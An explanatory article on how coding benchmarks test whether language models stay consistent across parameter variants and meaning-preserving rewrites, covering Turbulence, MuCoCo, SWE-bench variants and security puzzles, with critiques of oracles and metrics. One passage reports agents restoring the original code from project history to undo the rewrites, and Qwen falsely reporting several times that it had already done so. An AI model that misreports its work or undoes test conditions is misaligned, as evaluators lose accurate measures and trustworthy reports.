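The advice is impossible to follow with many newer models. *PerfArena* (2026), which compares the speed of programs written by different models, requested temperature zero wherever the model's provider allowed it. Only grok-4.6 and glm-5.3-flash ran at that setting. Google's service ignored the request for gemini-3.8-flash, and DeepSeek's ignored it for deepseek-v4.1-flash in its default mode. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only the default temperature for their reasoning models.

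### Where the programs went wrong

On average, 35.3% of the programs in the Turbulence study were wrong. Of the wrong programs, more than nine in ten ran normally but returned a wrong result. Few had invalid syntax, crashed, or ran out of time or memory.

About a fifth of the wrong programs passed all the unit tests and failed only in the comparison with the reference solution. For Claude 3.5 Haiku at temperature zero, the share was more than half. Its accuracy was 82.3%, but would have been 91.3% with the unit tests alone. Testing more variants would not have corrected this overestimate, because faulty programs would have passed the same weak tests for each variant.

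Honarvar and colleagues noticed that many wrong results involved ranges that start at 0, or whose bounds are equal or differ by one. In one variant, the function had to return all positive integers in a list "from index 0 to index 1, both inclusive". For the list [4, 6, 8], the correct answer is [4, 6]. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that used the values at those positions, 4 and 6, as the ends of a numerical range, so it returned [4, 5, 6], even though 5 isn't in the list.

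Another question asked for the sum of a number's divisors between 3 and 4, inclusive. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a function that returns 0 for every number, but the correct answer for the number 3 is 3. Returning 0 would be correct if the bounds were exclusive, since no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

Spaces led to errors in a template about inserting one character after every occurrence of another. When the question called for a "W" after every space, Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, put it before the space instead.

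Other mistakes have no evident connection to the values in the question. GPT-3.5 had to find the prime factors of the integer at index 85 of a list, and its program returned the wrong result if that integer was 2. The program would have had the same fault at index 3 or 40. Claude 3.5 Haiku also made a range error with ordinary bounds. When asked for the positive integers between index 1 and index 7, excluding both, it used lst[1:7] instead of lst[2:7], so it included the element at index 1.

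The researchers' main example of inconsistent generalisation is a question about how many rectangular blocks of a matrix (a grid of numbers) contain exactly p integers. At its default temperature, Llama-3.1-405B wrote five correct programs for p = 107 and five incorrect ones for p = 111. The incorrect program shown in the paper counts only the non-zero entries in each block. That would be just as wrong for 107, and nothing about 111 explains the mistake.

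### Do the gaps show a failure to reason?

Honarvar and colleagues doubt that a model with such gaps can truly reason, but they allow that the training data could also be the cause and that occasional failures may come from randomness rather than a lack of reasoning. Their results are also consistent with several other explanations.

A model may misunderstand the question in the same way every time but give wrong answers for only some values. Suppose it always writes lst[p1:p2] when the bounds are exclusive, as Haiku did for 1 and 7. For 5 and 5, lst[5:5] is correctly empty, because no index lies strictly between the bounds. For 5 and 6, the result should also be empty, but lst[5:6] contains one element. The model would solve the variants with equal bounds and fail the others, and Turbulence would class this as inconsistent generalisation, even though the model applied the same wrong rule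 throughout.

The questions may also differ in difficulty, and the published results for individual templates offer some evidence of this. On 15 of the 60 templates, every model failed at least one variant in all five runs, at both temperature settings. These 15 include questions about palindromes, factorials and slices of lists. At the default temperature, GPT-4o had 21 templates with at least one unsolved variant and GPT-4 had 23, and both totals include all 15. If the two models' sets of templates with unsolved variants were unrelated, we would expect only about eight to overlap.

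Such a large overlap suggests that the questions themselves cause much of the problem. Some values may make a question confusing or lead to a common mistake, and a faulty test could make a variant impossible for every model. The per-template results don't show whether different models failed on the same values. If the models did, those variants would be the first to check by hand.

How often a gap appears also depends on the generator. Random three-digit indices are rarely equal or consecutive, so the unusual cases come largely from smaller numbers or values the researchers picked. One failure on such a value among 100 changes the result from perfect success to inconsistent generalisation. The category counts therefore depend on the choice of values as well as on the models. Accuracy is less affected, because one failed variant lowers it by only 0.01.

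People also make off-by-one errors at the ends of ranges, and it would be odd to conclude from one such error that a programmer can't reason. A comparison with human performance would help interpret the models' errors, but the two programmers who checked the templates solved only one variant of each.

To narrow down the cause, an evaluator could have the same model write one general function that takes p1 and p2 as arguments, then run it with the values that caused failures. A programmer would normally write such a function, but Turbulence requires a separate program for each pair of indices. If the function returned the right results, the model would evidently be able to solve the task and fail only because of how certain values appear in the question. If the function failed for the same values, a misunderstanding of the task would be more likely.

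The study shows only that when a model from 2024 wrote a correct program for one set of values, this was unreliable evidence that it would succeed with another set, even on short tasks it usually got right. This matters for fixed benchmarks whether or not the cause is a failure to reason.

### Template benchmarks and newer models

Jeremy Bradbury and his co-author More also used templates in HumanEval_T, presented in 2025, to produce new forms of the original HumanEval tasks. They wanted to stop models from benefiting if they had seen the public benchmark during training. According to Honarvar and colleagues, the new tasks are equivalent variants, unlike the parameter variants in Turbulence.

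There appear to be no published Turbulence scores for individual models from 2025 or 2026. The study didn't include any reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was already available when the researchers ran their experiments, but they had no API access to it, and it would have been too expensive.

Chua, Lwin and Soremekun (2026) reused the templates in *MuCoCo* as a baseline for their own method of testing consistency. They made new sets of values and kept the 5,612 that passed a validity check. They then compared pairs of variants from the same template, counting a pair as inconsistent if the model solved only one variant or failed both in different ways. Of 272,888 pairs of programs, 7.46% were inconsistent.

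They don't break this result down by model, but their total is consistent with a single model, since 5,612 variants spread over 60 templates yield about 260,000 to 277,000 pairs within templates. Their example answers come from GPT-4o. The run is recent, but the model is probably one that Turbulence had already covered.

The percentage is also hard to compare with the earlier scores. If a model failed 4 of the 100 variants in every family, about 7.8% of pairs would be inconsistent, with one success and one failure. If it failed half the variants in 9 of the 60 families and none in the rest, the figure would be 7.6%. These figures are nearly the same, even though the first pattern would suggest small gaps everywhere and the second would suggest serious problems with a few templates. A model that failed every variant would have no inconsistent pairs.

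Chua and colleagues also had the model predict the output of finished programs, and 73.78% of pairs were inconsistent. A mix of right and wrong answers can't explain all of these, because even a family of 100 split evenly between right and wrong has only 50.5% mixed pairs. Many of the pairs must contain two different wrong answers.

Several benchmarks from 2026 generate tasks for newer models, but they change other things. *PerfCodeBench* (2026), which measures the speed and correctness of a model's code, expands its templates by varying the size or density of the input data. This changes the workload, but the program still has to compute the same thing.

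*Codoku* (2026) generates puzzles in which an agent must fill in parts of a program so that a checker accepts the result. Its parameters control the program's size and how many times its loops run. Five frontier models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best result on the large ones was 54%. The lower score on large puzzles doesn't indicate inconsistency, because the parameters are meant to change how complex a puzzle is.

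*CodeWalk* (2026) makes harder tasks by combining simpler ones, such as by putting several bugs into one software project. If a model repairs each bug with probability p and the failures are independent, it repairs all N with probability p^N. With p = 0.9 and N = 4, that is about 66%. Success rates fell as N rose for all three models tested: Kimi-K3, GPT-5.6-Sol and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Independent failures explained the small model's decline. The two stronger models did worse than p^N predicts, because they could often fix the bugs one at a time but not together.

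These results show that generated tasks can still be hard for current models, but the difficulty comes from larger or more complicated problems. They don't show whether a model that can sum the even numbers from index 1 to index 8 still fails for some other pair of indices. Newer models probably make far fewer mistakes on tasks this short, and any remaining gaps may be rare. An evaluator could measure these gaps by running Turbulence again, but its templates are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. New templates of the same kind would avoid this problem.

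## Do scores hold when a task is rewritten without changing its meaning?

Equivalent variants change only the wording or the code that the model sees, so the original tests still apply, whereas Turbulence changes the values in a question and needs new expected answers for each variant. Researchers can therefore turn an existing benchmark into a set of task families with little work, and they have done so for short functions, whole software projects and security puzzles.

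### The main rewrites

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, illustrate several common rewrites with a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. With one variable renamed for clarity, it looks like this:

```
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
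        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing `n` by 2, so it is 0 when `n` is even. The `else` branch adds nothing and only shows how a rewrite can swap the two branches. Each change below leaves the result the same for every list.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total = 0` | `uoWIfiQc = 0`, with the same new name everywhere else |
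| Loop conversion | `for n in nums:` | `i = 0`, then `while i < len(nums):`, with `n = nums[i]` at the start of the loop and `i += 1` at the end |
| Swapped branches | `if n % 2 == 0:` add `n`, otherwise add 0 | `if not n % 2 == 0:` add 0, otherwise add `n` |
| Mirrored comparison | `n % 2 == 0` | `0 == n % 2` |
| Unfolded constant | `n % 2` | `n % (1 + 1)` |
| Dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) | `return total` | `if False: x = 1`, then `return total` |
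| Reworded instructions | "Return the sum of the even numbers in the list" | "Add up every even number in the list and return the result" |

The rewrites an evaluator can use depend on the task. If the model has to write a function from a description, there is no function body to rewrite, so the evaluator can change only the description, the examples and the names. If the model has to predict what a given program returns, or repair a bug in existing software, the evaluator can use all the code rewrites.

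In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the simplest metamorphic relation between two inputs is f(x₁) = f(x₂). Output prediction fits this directly. If the function above returns 20 for some list, the renamed function also returns 20, and the model should answer 20 both times. When the model writes code, the relation instead links its chances of success on the two versions:

s(r(t)) = s(t)

Here t is the original task, r(t) is the rewritten one, and s is the probability that the model solves a task in one run. The drop caused by the rewrite is s(t) − s(r(t)).

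### Short functions

ReCode, a 2023 benchmark, altered descriptions, names and syntax. Drăgoi notes in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (2026) that small changes could lead models to write very different code. MuCoCo, from April 2026, covers newer models and more kinds of task. Its 11 rewrites are lexical (new names or different quotation marks), syntactic (different forms of loop) or logical (for example, `not False` instead of `True`).

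Chua and colleagues applied these rewrites to four benchmarks. In HumanEval and BigCodeBench, the model writes a program from a description. In CruxEval, it predicts what a program returns, or says whether a given input leads to a given output. The researchers also turned HumanEval's tests into questions like CruxEval's. In CodeMMLU, the model chooses the missing part of a program from four options.

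For each task, MuCoCo first checks that the rewrite is possible. For example, it can convert a `for` loop only if the task contains one. It then makes the change and runs the tests to confirm that the reference solution still passes. The model answers both versions, and MuCoCo treats the pair as inconsistent if only one answer is right or if both are wrong in different ways, the same rule as in the Turbulence comparison.

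Of 147,935 pairs from seven models, 14.8% were inconsistent. The rates for individual models depend heavily on the type of task:

| Model | Inconsistent pairs, all tasks | Inconsistent pairs, writing programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Codestral | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 16.2% |
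| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.2% | 43.7% |

Over all tasks, GPT-5 looks about six times as consistent as GPT-4o. The gap is much smaller when the models write programs, which is what most coding benchmarks measure. GPT-5's low overall inconsistency rate comes from questions about finished code, which it almost always answered correctly in both versions.

Inconsistency also differs from a loss of accuracy. In 44.5% of the inconsistent pairs, both answers were wrong, so the rewrite did not lower the model's score. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer made up only 8.2% of the total, and in many of these the model got the rewritten version right. For example, GPT-4o had to predict the output of a function that adds up the numbers divisible by 4 in part of a list. It answered −1114 because it wrongly included −442. After MuCoCo replaced the condition "A or B" with the equivalent "not (not A and not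 B)", GPT-4o gave the correct answer, −672.

Chua and colleagues counted about 45,600 wrong answers to the rewritten tasks and 43,400 to the originals in the same pairs. Accuracy fell by only about 1.4 percentage points, even though 14.8% of the pairs were inconsistent. In a smaller experiment, applying two rewrites instead of one raised the inconsistency rate from 19.4% to 25.2%, but accuracy was slightly higher (65.7% against 63.6%). Some inconsistency would also occur if the model answered the same question twice.

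Whether new names or new logic cause more inconsistency also depends on the type of task. Lexical rewrites had the highest overall rate of inconsistency, at 16.3%, compared with 13.9% for logical rewrites and 11.6% for syntactic ones. But only lexical rewrites can be used when the model writes the program, and those tasks had the most inconsistencies. On the multiple-choice questions, the rate was 38.5% for logical rewrites and 10.0% for lexical ones.

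### Does finding more failures make a better test?

Chua and colleagues describe MuCoCo as up to six times as effective as Turbulence. The baseline was their comparison of Turbulence variants with different values. For MuCoCo, they used the same templates but kept the values and applied the rewrites. MuCoCo found 1,781,288 inconsistent pairs and Turbulence found 279,241, a ratio of 6.4. However, the MuCoCo experiment also had 5.2 times as many pairs, and the rates are much closer:

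| What the model had to do | Different values (Turbulence) | Rewrites (MuCoCo) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Say whether an input leads to an output | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Predict an output | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| All tasks | 33.8% | 41.4% |

MuCoCo's inconsistency rate is higher than Turbulence's overall, but at most a rounding error higher on any single task. The overall rates differ because writing programs, which produced few inconsistencies, accounts for 33% of Turbulence's pairs but only 13% of MuCoCo's. If MuCoCo had the same mix of tasks as Turbulence, its overall rate would be 33.1%, slightly below Turbulence's.

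Even if MuCoCo is better at finding failures, that would not make it a better measure of capability. Deleting all the easy tasks from a benchmark would also expose more failures per test, but it would make the estimate of capability worse. Similarly, SWE-ABS's targeted tests don't show how often a faulty patch would fail in use.

The two methods find different failures. A model can answer a question correctly for every pair of indices and still fail when a condition is written in an unusual way, or the reverse, so neither kind of variant can replace the other.

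### Much larger drops in output prediction

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on output prediction with five rewrites and reported far larger effects. In one example, SemCoder correctly predicted the output of a short function, and Qwen2.5-Coder did so after a correction. When the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models failed, even after five rounds of feedback.

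Across all their experiments, performance fell by up to 70%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had some of the largest drops. The 70% is not directly comparable to GPT-5's 2.9% in MuCoCo, because it is the worst result among many combinations and the 2.9% is an average. The largest drops came from loop unrolling, which shortens a loop by one or two iterations and puts copies of the missing iterations after it. MuCoCo doesn't use this rewrite.

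The printed example of loop unrolling is also wrong, because the rewritten function adds the last number in the list even if it is odd, which the original does not do. If the software that generated the variants made the same mistake, a model that correctly predicted the new program's output would have been marked wrong. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well recent models handle rewritten code.

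### Reworded instructions

People describe what they want from a model in their own words far more often than they ask it to predict a program's output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, made 12,834 variants of HumanEval's 164 prompts in ten ways. They put typos and synonyms into function names, argument names and descriptions, had GPT-4o rephrase or improve the descriptions, and added or removed examples. They then ran five models ten times on each variant. All five had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which was small even at the time.

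Average pass@1 fell by between 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points. DeepSeek's model, the strongest of the five, went from 68.0% to 64.4%. InCoder, the weakest, went from 7.9% to 6.6%. InCoder's drop is smaller in points, but it amounts to 16% of its original successes, compared with 5% for DeepSeek. A ranking of the models by robustness would therefore depend on whether the evaluator measures the drop in percentage points or as a share of the original score.

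The type of change mattered more than these averages suggest. For DeepSeek's model, the results included:

| Change to the prompt | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| Typos in argument names | 68.9% |
| Typos in the description | 65.4% |
| Synonyms in the description | 65.2% |
| Description rephrased by GPT-4o | 60.1% |
| Examples removed | 56.3% |

Removing the examples had the largest effect, but it also removes information, so the variant isn't strictly equivalent to the original. Rephrasing can also remove information by accident. One original prompt asks for the numbers "from 0 to n, including n", and a rephrased version leaves out the last two words, so the model has to infer from the examples in the prompt that n belongs in the result. Some of the drop from 68.0% to 60.1% may come from such omissions rather than from the unfamiliar wording.

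Wang and colleagues also report the pass rate for the best wording of each task, which for DeepSeek's model was usually 78% or 79%. They conclude that benchmarks with one prompt per task are unfair to models. But the best-wording pass rate is too generous, because with up to ten wordings and ten runs each, the highest score will usually exceed the original wording's score even if all the wordings are equally good.

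### Agents in whole repositories

A model that answers in one attempt can use only the text it is given, while an agent can search a project, run programs and correct its own mistakes. A confusing variable name might therefore add a few steps to an agent's work without making it fail the task. Repository tasks also contain much more code that can be rewritten.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each task gives the agent a written report of an issue, usually a bug, to resolve. They changed only the project's code and kept the report and tests the same. Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all 54 tasks, so the results provide little evidence about tasks at the limit of a model's ability.

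The researchers used 14 rewrites, including most of those in the first table. Two others add decoys. One adds an unused variable containing a phrase from the issue report, and the other adds a method that does nothing but whose name appears in the report. An agent that searches the project for these words will find the decoys along with the real code.

A random sampler creates each variant as follows:

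1. It copies the repository and picks 3 of the 14 rewrites at random.
2. For each rewrite, it draws a number p between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with probability p. It never changes the test files, and it always includes the files that the reference patch edits.
3. In each included file, it picks at random 70% of the places where the rewrite is possible and changes them.
4. If a rewrite plants decoys, a language model first extracts suitable names or phrases from the issue report. The sampler uses up to five of them and caps the number of files at ten, not counting those in the reference patch.

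The sampler draws a new p for each rewrite, so some variants differ from the original in a few places and others differ almost everywhere. In a typical task, the rewrites affected about 7% of the lines of code, not counting new lines. The sampler doesn't use agents' performance to choose changes, so a tool that searched for the most harmful ones could produce larger drops in scores.

Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. They show that one run on each of the 20 variants estimates the average more precisely than repeated runs on fewer variants. They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each in two agent programs. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode provides about a dozen tools and can hand parts of the work to other agents. Across the two benchmarks, this makes 16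 configurations and 17,280 runs.

| Agent software | Benchmark | Solved, original code | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in 6 of those the drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The rate rose by less than one point in each of the other three configurations.

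Three of the 26 SWE-bench Pro tasks account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. On one of them, the success rate fell by 50 points, enough to lower the average by 1.9 points. Some tasks became easier. On one from the plotting library seaborn, MiniMax's success rate in OpenCode rose by 55 points. An average drop of two points therefore doesn't mean that every task became slightly harder, and a different selection of tasks could give a noticeably different average.

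The ranking of the models by success rate stayed the same, except that MiniMax and Qwen swapped places in OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, where they had been 0.2 points apart. The ranking of the models by size of drop depended on the agent software. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen had the smallest drop of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the largest in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode.

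Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, software and tasks, which they call a jagged frontier. Some of the reshuffling may be noise, since ten of the 16 drops are indistinguishable from zero. But the results do not support ranking models by robustness from a single setup.

The rewrites can also make tasks more expensive to solve, which success rates don't measure. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, token costs rose by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, they rose by 8.8% to 12.6% for OpenCode but hardly changed for mini-SWE agent. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from more expensive steps. On the rewritten SWE-bench Verified tasks, Opus in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much per step.

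### What agents do with rewritten code

Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs to see how agents dealt with the changes. In one run on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax noted that the code looked obfuscated. It checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before fixing the bug. Qwen also undid the changes in the plotting library Matplotlib, after several false reports that it had already done so.

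If an agent restores the original code, it is solving the original task, and its result no longer measures the effect of the rewrite. This happened often in early trials with many decoys, so the sampler limits how many files can contain them. An evaluator could also remove the project's history before the run, so the agent has no earlier version to restore. Real projects with confusing code usually have no clean copy to restore either.

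Other agents kept the rewritten code and either simplified it or worked around it. The sampler had wrapped parts of qutebrowser in complicated conditions that were always true. Opus identified these conditions and simplified them in its patch, which took extra work and increased the chance of breaking something. In another run, MiniMax avoided the rewritten files and looked for the information elsewhere in the project.

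Some changes misled the agents. In Open Library, a library catalogue, Opus searched for a phrase from the issue report and found mostly decoys. In pytest, a tool for running tests, a test failed near a string that the sampler had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string and submitted an incorrect patch. But in a run on the Requests library, Opus opened rewritten files several times and never commented on them.

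The researchers chose these runs because something unusual had happened or because the rewrites seemed likely to have interfered, so the examples show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

### A second study of coding agents

Drăgoi's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology found even less effect on success. It tested two commercial agents on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex ran GPT-5.1-codex. Each task had four versions: the original, a second with about 900 new names, a third that also had different loops and conditions, and a fourth that combined all these changes with a new order for the methods in each class. GPT-5 mini chose plausible new names rather than random letters and updated the task description to match.

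With ten runs per version, Claude Code scored between 1.6 and 2.6 points higher on the rewritten versions than on the originals. Codex's changes ranged from −0.3 to +1.3 points. None of these average differences was statistically significant, but a separate rank-based test did show that Claude Code performed better with all the rewrites than with none. Drăgoi suggests that the unfamiliar code may have led Claude Code to explore more of the project.

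There is some evidence for this. With all the rewrites applied, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and Codex 14.3% more, and both searched more often. But only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant, and only barely, with complete records for 13 of the 25 tasks. Costs showed no clear change, unlike in the study by Mahmud and colleagues.

The results are weaker evidence of stable performance than they appear, because the score is the share of tests that pass. A patch that fails one test out of 200 scores 99.5%, while SWE-bench would count it as a failure. Most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which passed before the agent changed the code. An agent could therefore fix fewer bugs on rewritten tasks and still score almost the same. Codex's score on the same version of a task also varied by about 10.6 points from run to run, far more than any of the differences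 between versions.

### Combining rewrites in security puzzles

Some of the researchers behind Turbulence have applied task families to cyber-security agents. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 puzzles from two public collections, choosing ones that earlier models could solve reliably. In each puzzle, the agent has to recover a hidden piece of text with the help of some Python code. They used 24 versions of each puzzle, including the original, and 13 model configurations attempted every version five times.

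| Version of the code | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |

All the added code was inert, so each puzzle could be solved the same way as before. Each addition alone had little effect, except for loops, but all four together had a large one. If the four had reduced success independently, the agents would still have solved about 82% of the puzzles. They solved 64.0%, even though the combined version contained less of each addition and was about as long as a version with only one. Success ranged from 22.9% to 28.8% on twelve further versions made with an automatic obfuscation tool.

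Of the failures, 97.9% were runs that reached the limit of 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and only 1.1% came from repeated wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues therefore measured how often agents could solve a puzzle within a fixed token limit, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap. Mahmud and colleagues saw a milder form of the same pattern, in which more configurations had rising costs than falling success rates.

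### Do newer models lose less?

These studies use different measures, so their percentages can't all be compared directly. In MuCoCo, 14.8% of pairs were inconsistent, but accuracy fell by about 1.4 points, less than the largest drop in *A Jagged Frontier*, 6.7 points. Drăgoi's scores count tests rather than tasks. Comparisons between generations of models are only meaningful within a study that tested both in the same way.

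The clearest comparison between older and newer models is in MuCoCo, where GPT-5, released a year after GPT-4o, had an inconsistency rate 84% lower over all tasks but only 22% lower for writing programs. The older models that Wang and colleagues tested show no trend by release year. InCoder and CodeGen, from 2022, lost 1.3 and 2.7 points, while Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's model, from 2024, lost 1.0 and 3.6. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found some of the largest drops in the newest models they tested, but these models also had the highest original scores, so they could lose more points.

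For agents with models from late 2025 and early 2026, ordinary rewrites typically changed the success rate by a few percentage points at most. The rate dropped more when researchers added several kinds of useless code at once or deliberately obscured the code. These agents may be less affected than the models in earlier studies because they can run code and check their work, or because their underlying models are stronger. None of the experiments separates these explanations. Doing so would require testing the same model on the same variants with and without its tools.

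## Is each variant valid, and as hard as the original?

When an agent's success rate falls by two percentage points on rewritten code, a few broken variants could be the whole cause. Suppose a model solves the original tasks with probability s, and a share e of the variants is unsolvable because of a mistake in the question or the tests. Even if the rewrites don't affect the model at all, its success rate drops by

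e × s

In the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, agents using OpenCode solved 81.2% of the original SWE-bench Verified tasks and lost 1.9 points on the variants. Unsolvable variants would explain this drop if they made up 2.3% of the total. Nothing suggests that this happened, but an evaluator can interpret such small drops only if very few variants contain errors. Failing a variant is evidence against the model only if the question is clear, the oracle is right and the variant is no harder than the original.

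### Unclear questions and faulty oracles

Honarvar and colleagues asked two experienced Python programmers to independently solve one variant of each of Turbulence's 60 templates. They then compared the solutions with the oracles and investigated every disagreement. Ten templates needed clearer wording, and ten oracles had bugs or gaps in their tests. These two groups may overlap, so between 10 and 20 of the 60 templates had a fault before this check. The programmers could only notice faults that affected the variants they solved, and Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may remain.

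They suggest that the evaluator either make an ambiguous question precise or keep its wording and avoid testing the ambiguous part. If the even-integers task didn't say whether "from index 1 to index 8" includes both ends, the tests could use only lists with odd numbers at those two positions. Every reading of the question would then give the same sum. But the faulty slice `lst[1:8]` would also pass, so the tests would be fairer but would catch fewer errors.

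A mistake in an oracle template affects every variant in the family. If the reference solution for the even-integers task used `lst[p1:p2]` instead of `lst[p1:p2 + 1]`, Turbulence would reject nearly every correct program for all 100 variants. With five runs per variant, the mistake would affect 500 programs for each model at each temperature setting, and 22,000 in the whole study. Each model's average accuracy would fall by at most 1.7 points, the same as if one task in a conventional 60-task benchmark had a faulty oracle. But 500 failures look like much stronger evidence of a weakness than five failures on a single task, even though one mistake caused them all and adding variants would only add more wrong verdicts.

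An oracle that is wrong for only some values is harder to notice. If one unit test for this template always used the same list of 50 numbers, the test would work for indices 1 to 8. But for indices 100 to 200, a program that reads each position directly would stop with an error, even if it were correct for every list that is long enough. The model would appear to handle small indices but not large ones.

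Chua and colleagues found signs of such problems when they generated new values for the Turbulence templates. They inserted each set of values into its template and ran the template's own tests. Of the 6,000 sets, 100 for each of 60 templates, 5,612 passed and 388 (6.5%) failed. The failures were unevenly spread across the templates. The values, the tests or the reference solutions could have been at fault.

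The figure shows that a template people have checked can still produce invalid variants. It is not an error rate for the original study, because the sets of values were new.

The models' results can help find suspicious templates. On one template that involves prime numbers, 29 of the 44 combinations of model and temperature solved no variants. The other 15 solved some, so the oracle doesn't reject every program. It could still be wrong for the variants that no model solved, so a person should solve a few of those by hand.

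### Do rewrites keep the meaning?

A rewrite preserves a program's meaning if, for every input, the program still returns the same value or raises the same error, has the same effects on the outside world, and stops in the same cases. Nobody can try every input, so Mahmud and colleagues relied on the existing tests of three SWE-bench projects, SymPy (which does algebra), sqlfluff (which checks database queries) and xarray (which handles tables of data with any number of dimensions). Together these projects have 42,971 tests. The researchers applied each of their 14 rewrites separately, everywhere it was possible, then ran all the tests and compared the results with those of the original code. No test result changed.

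This makes common mistakes unlikely, but as Mahmud and colleagues say, it is not a proof, because tests cover only part of what a program can do. For example, a careless rewrite might turn `a + b` into `b + a`. That is harmless for numbers, but in Python the plus sign also joins text, so `"sun" + "day"` would produce "daysun" instead of "sunday". If the tests reach that line only with numbers, they will still pass.

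Mahmud and colleagues did not retest the variants, each of which combines three rewrites. They argue that if every rewrite preserves the code's meaning, any sequence of them does too. This is true if each rewrite is safe on all code, including code from other projects and code that another rewrite has already changed. The experiment with the three projects tested neither case, though the agents also worked on other projects, such as Matplotlib and qutebrowser.

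MuCoCo does test every rewritten task, but HumanEval's original tests accept some wrong programs, so they could accept some faulty rewrites as well.

Many published rewrites have turned out to be faulty when researchers checked them by hand. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 rewrites from 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them, from four publications with suitable code for C and C++, and applied these to functions from real projects. After reading up to 20 results for each rewrite, they found that 23 of the 39 had changed the meaning of at least one function. One rewrite moved the declaration of `i` into a loop, which left `i` undefined in a later loop that still used it.

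The share of faulty variants can be lower than 59%, because a rewrite that spoils one function in 20 counts as faulty even though 95% of its variants are fine. Some of the rewrites also came from tools built for other purposes and failed on unusual code that the tools' designers hadn't considered. But a faulty rewrite can also pass by luck. One that spoils 5% of functions has a 36% chance of leaving 20 randomly chosen functions intact.

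Hort and colleagues checked the functions by reading them. A benchmark that compiles and runs its variants would catch the undefined variable but may miss subtler changes. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) reports that one of its seven rewrites changes how a program handles errors but not how it behaves in normal use. Tests that never cause an error would not detect this change.

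Reworded instructions are harder to check because they can't be executed. Zheng and colleagues note that a small change in wording can change the right answer, so an evaluator who expects the same answer to every paraphrase will get false alarms. They cite one system in which language models produced correct follow-up tests over 99% of the time, but this was for data centres, autonomous vehicles and automata (abstract machines with a fixed set of states). Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for paraphrased programming tasks.

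Knowing what share of the paraphrases are unsolvable would help to interpret the largest drops. If 12% of GPT-4o's paraphrases had become unsolvable, that alone would account for the fall from 68.0% to 60.1% that Wang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's model. Comparing 100 randomly chosen paraphrases with their originals would show whether the share is closer to 2% or 12%.

### Harder values in the same template

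One of Honarvar and colleagues' own templates is a counterexample to their assumption that the questions in a family are about equally difficult. It asks for a function that takes a set and returns the number of its subsets of size p. For example, the set {a, b, c} has three subsets of size 2: {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A program can list all the subsets and count them, or calculate the number directly as C(n, p), where n is the size of the set. Python provides this as `math.comb`.

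Most of the models wrote programs that used too much time or memory when p was above 60. For p = 90, GPT-4o wrote a program that stores every subset in a list and then takes the length of the list. The table shows how quickly this becomes impractical, assuming the set has p + 5 elements and each stored element takes 8 bytes.

| p | Size of the set | Number of subsets | Memory for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
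| 10 | 15 | 3,003 | 0.2 MB |
| 60 | 65 | 8,259,888 | 4 GB |
| 90 | 95 | 57,940,519 | 42 GB |

Only two of the 44 combinations of model and temperature solved every variant of this template in every run. Another 37 solved some variants but failed at least one other in all five runs, which Turbulence classes as inconsistent generalisation. But a model that lists the subsets for both p = 10 and p = 90 uses the same method consistently. That method is fast enough for p = 10 but too slow for p = 90, so the variant with the larger value is a harder task.

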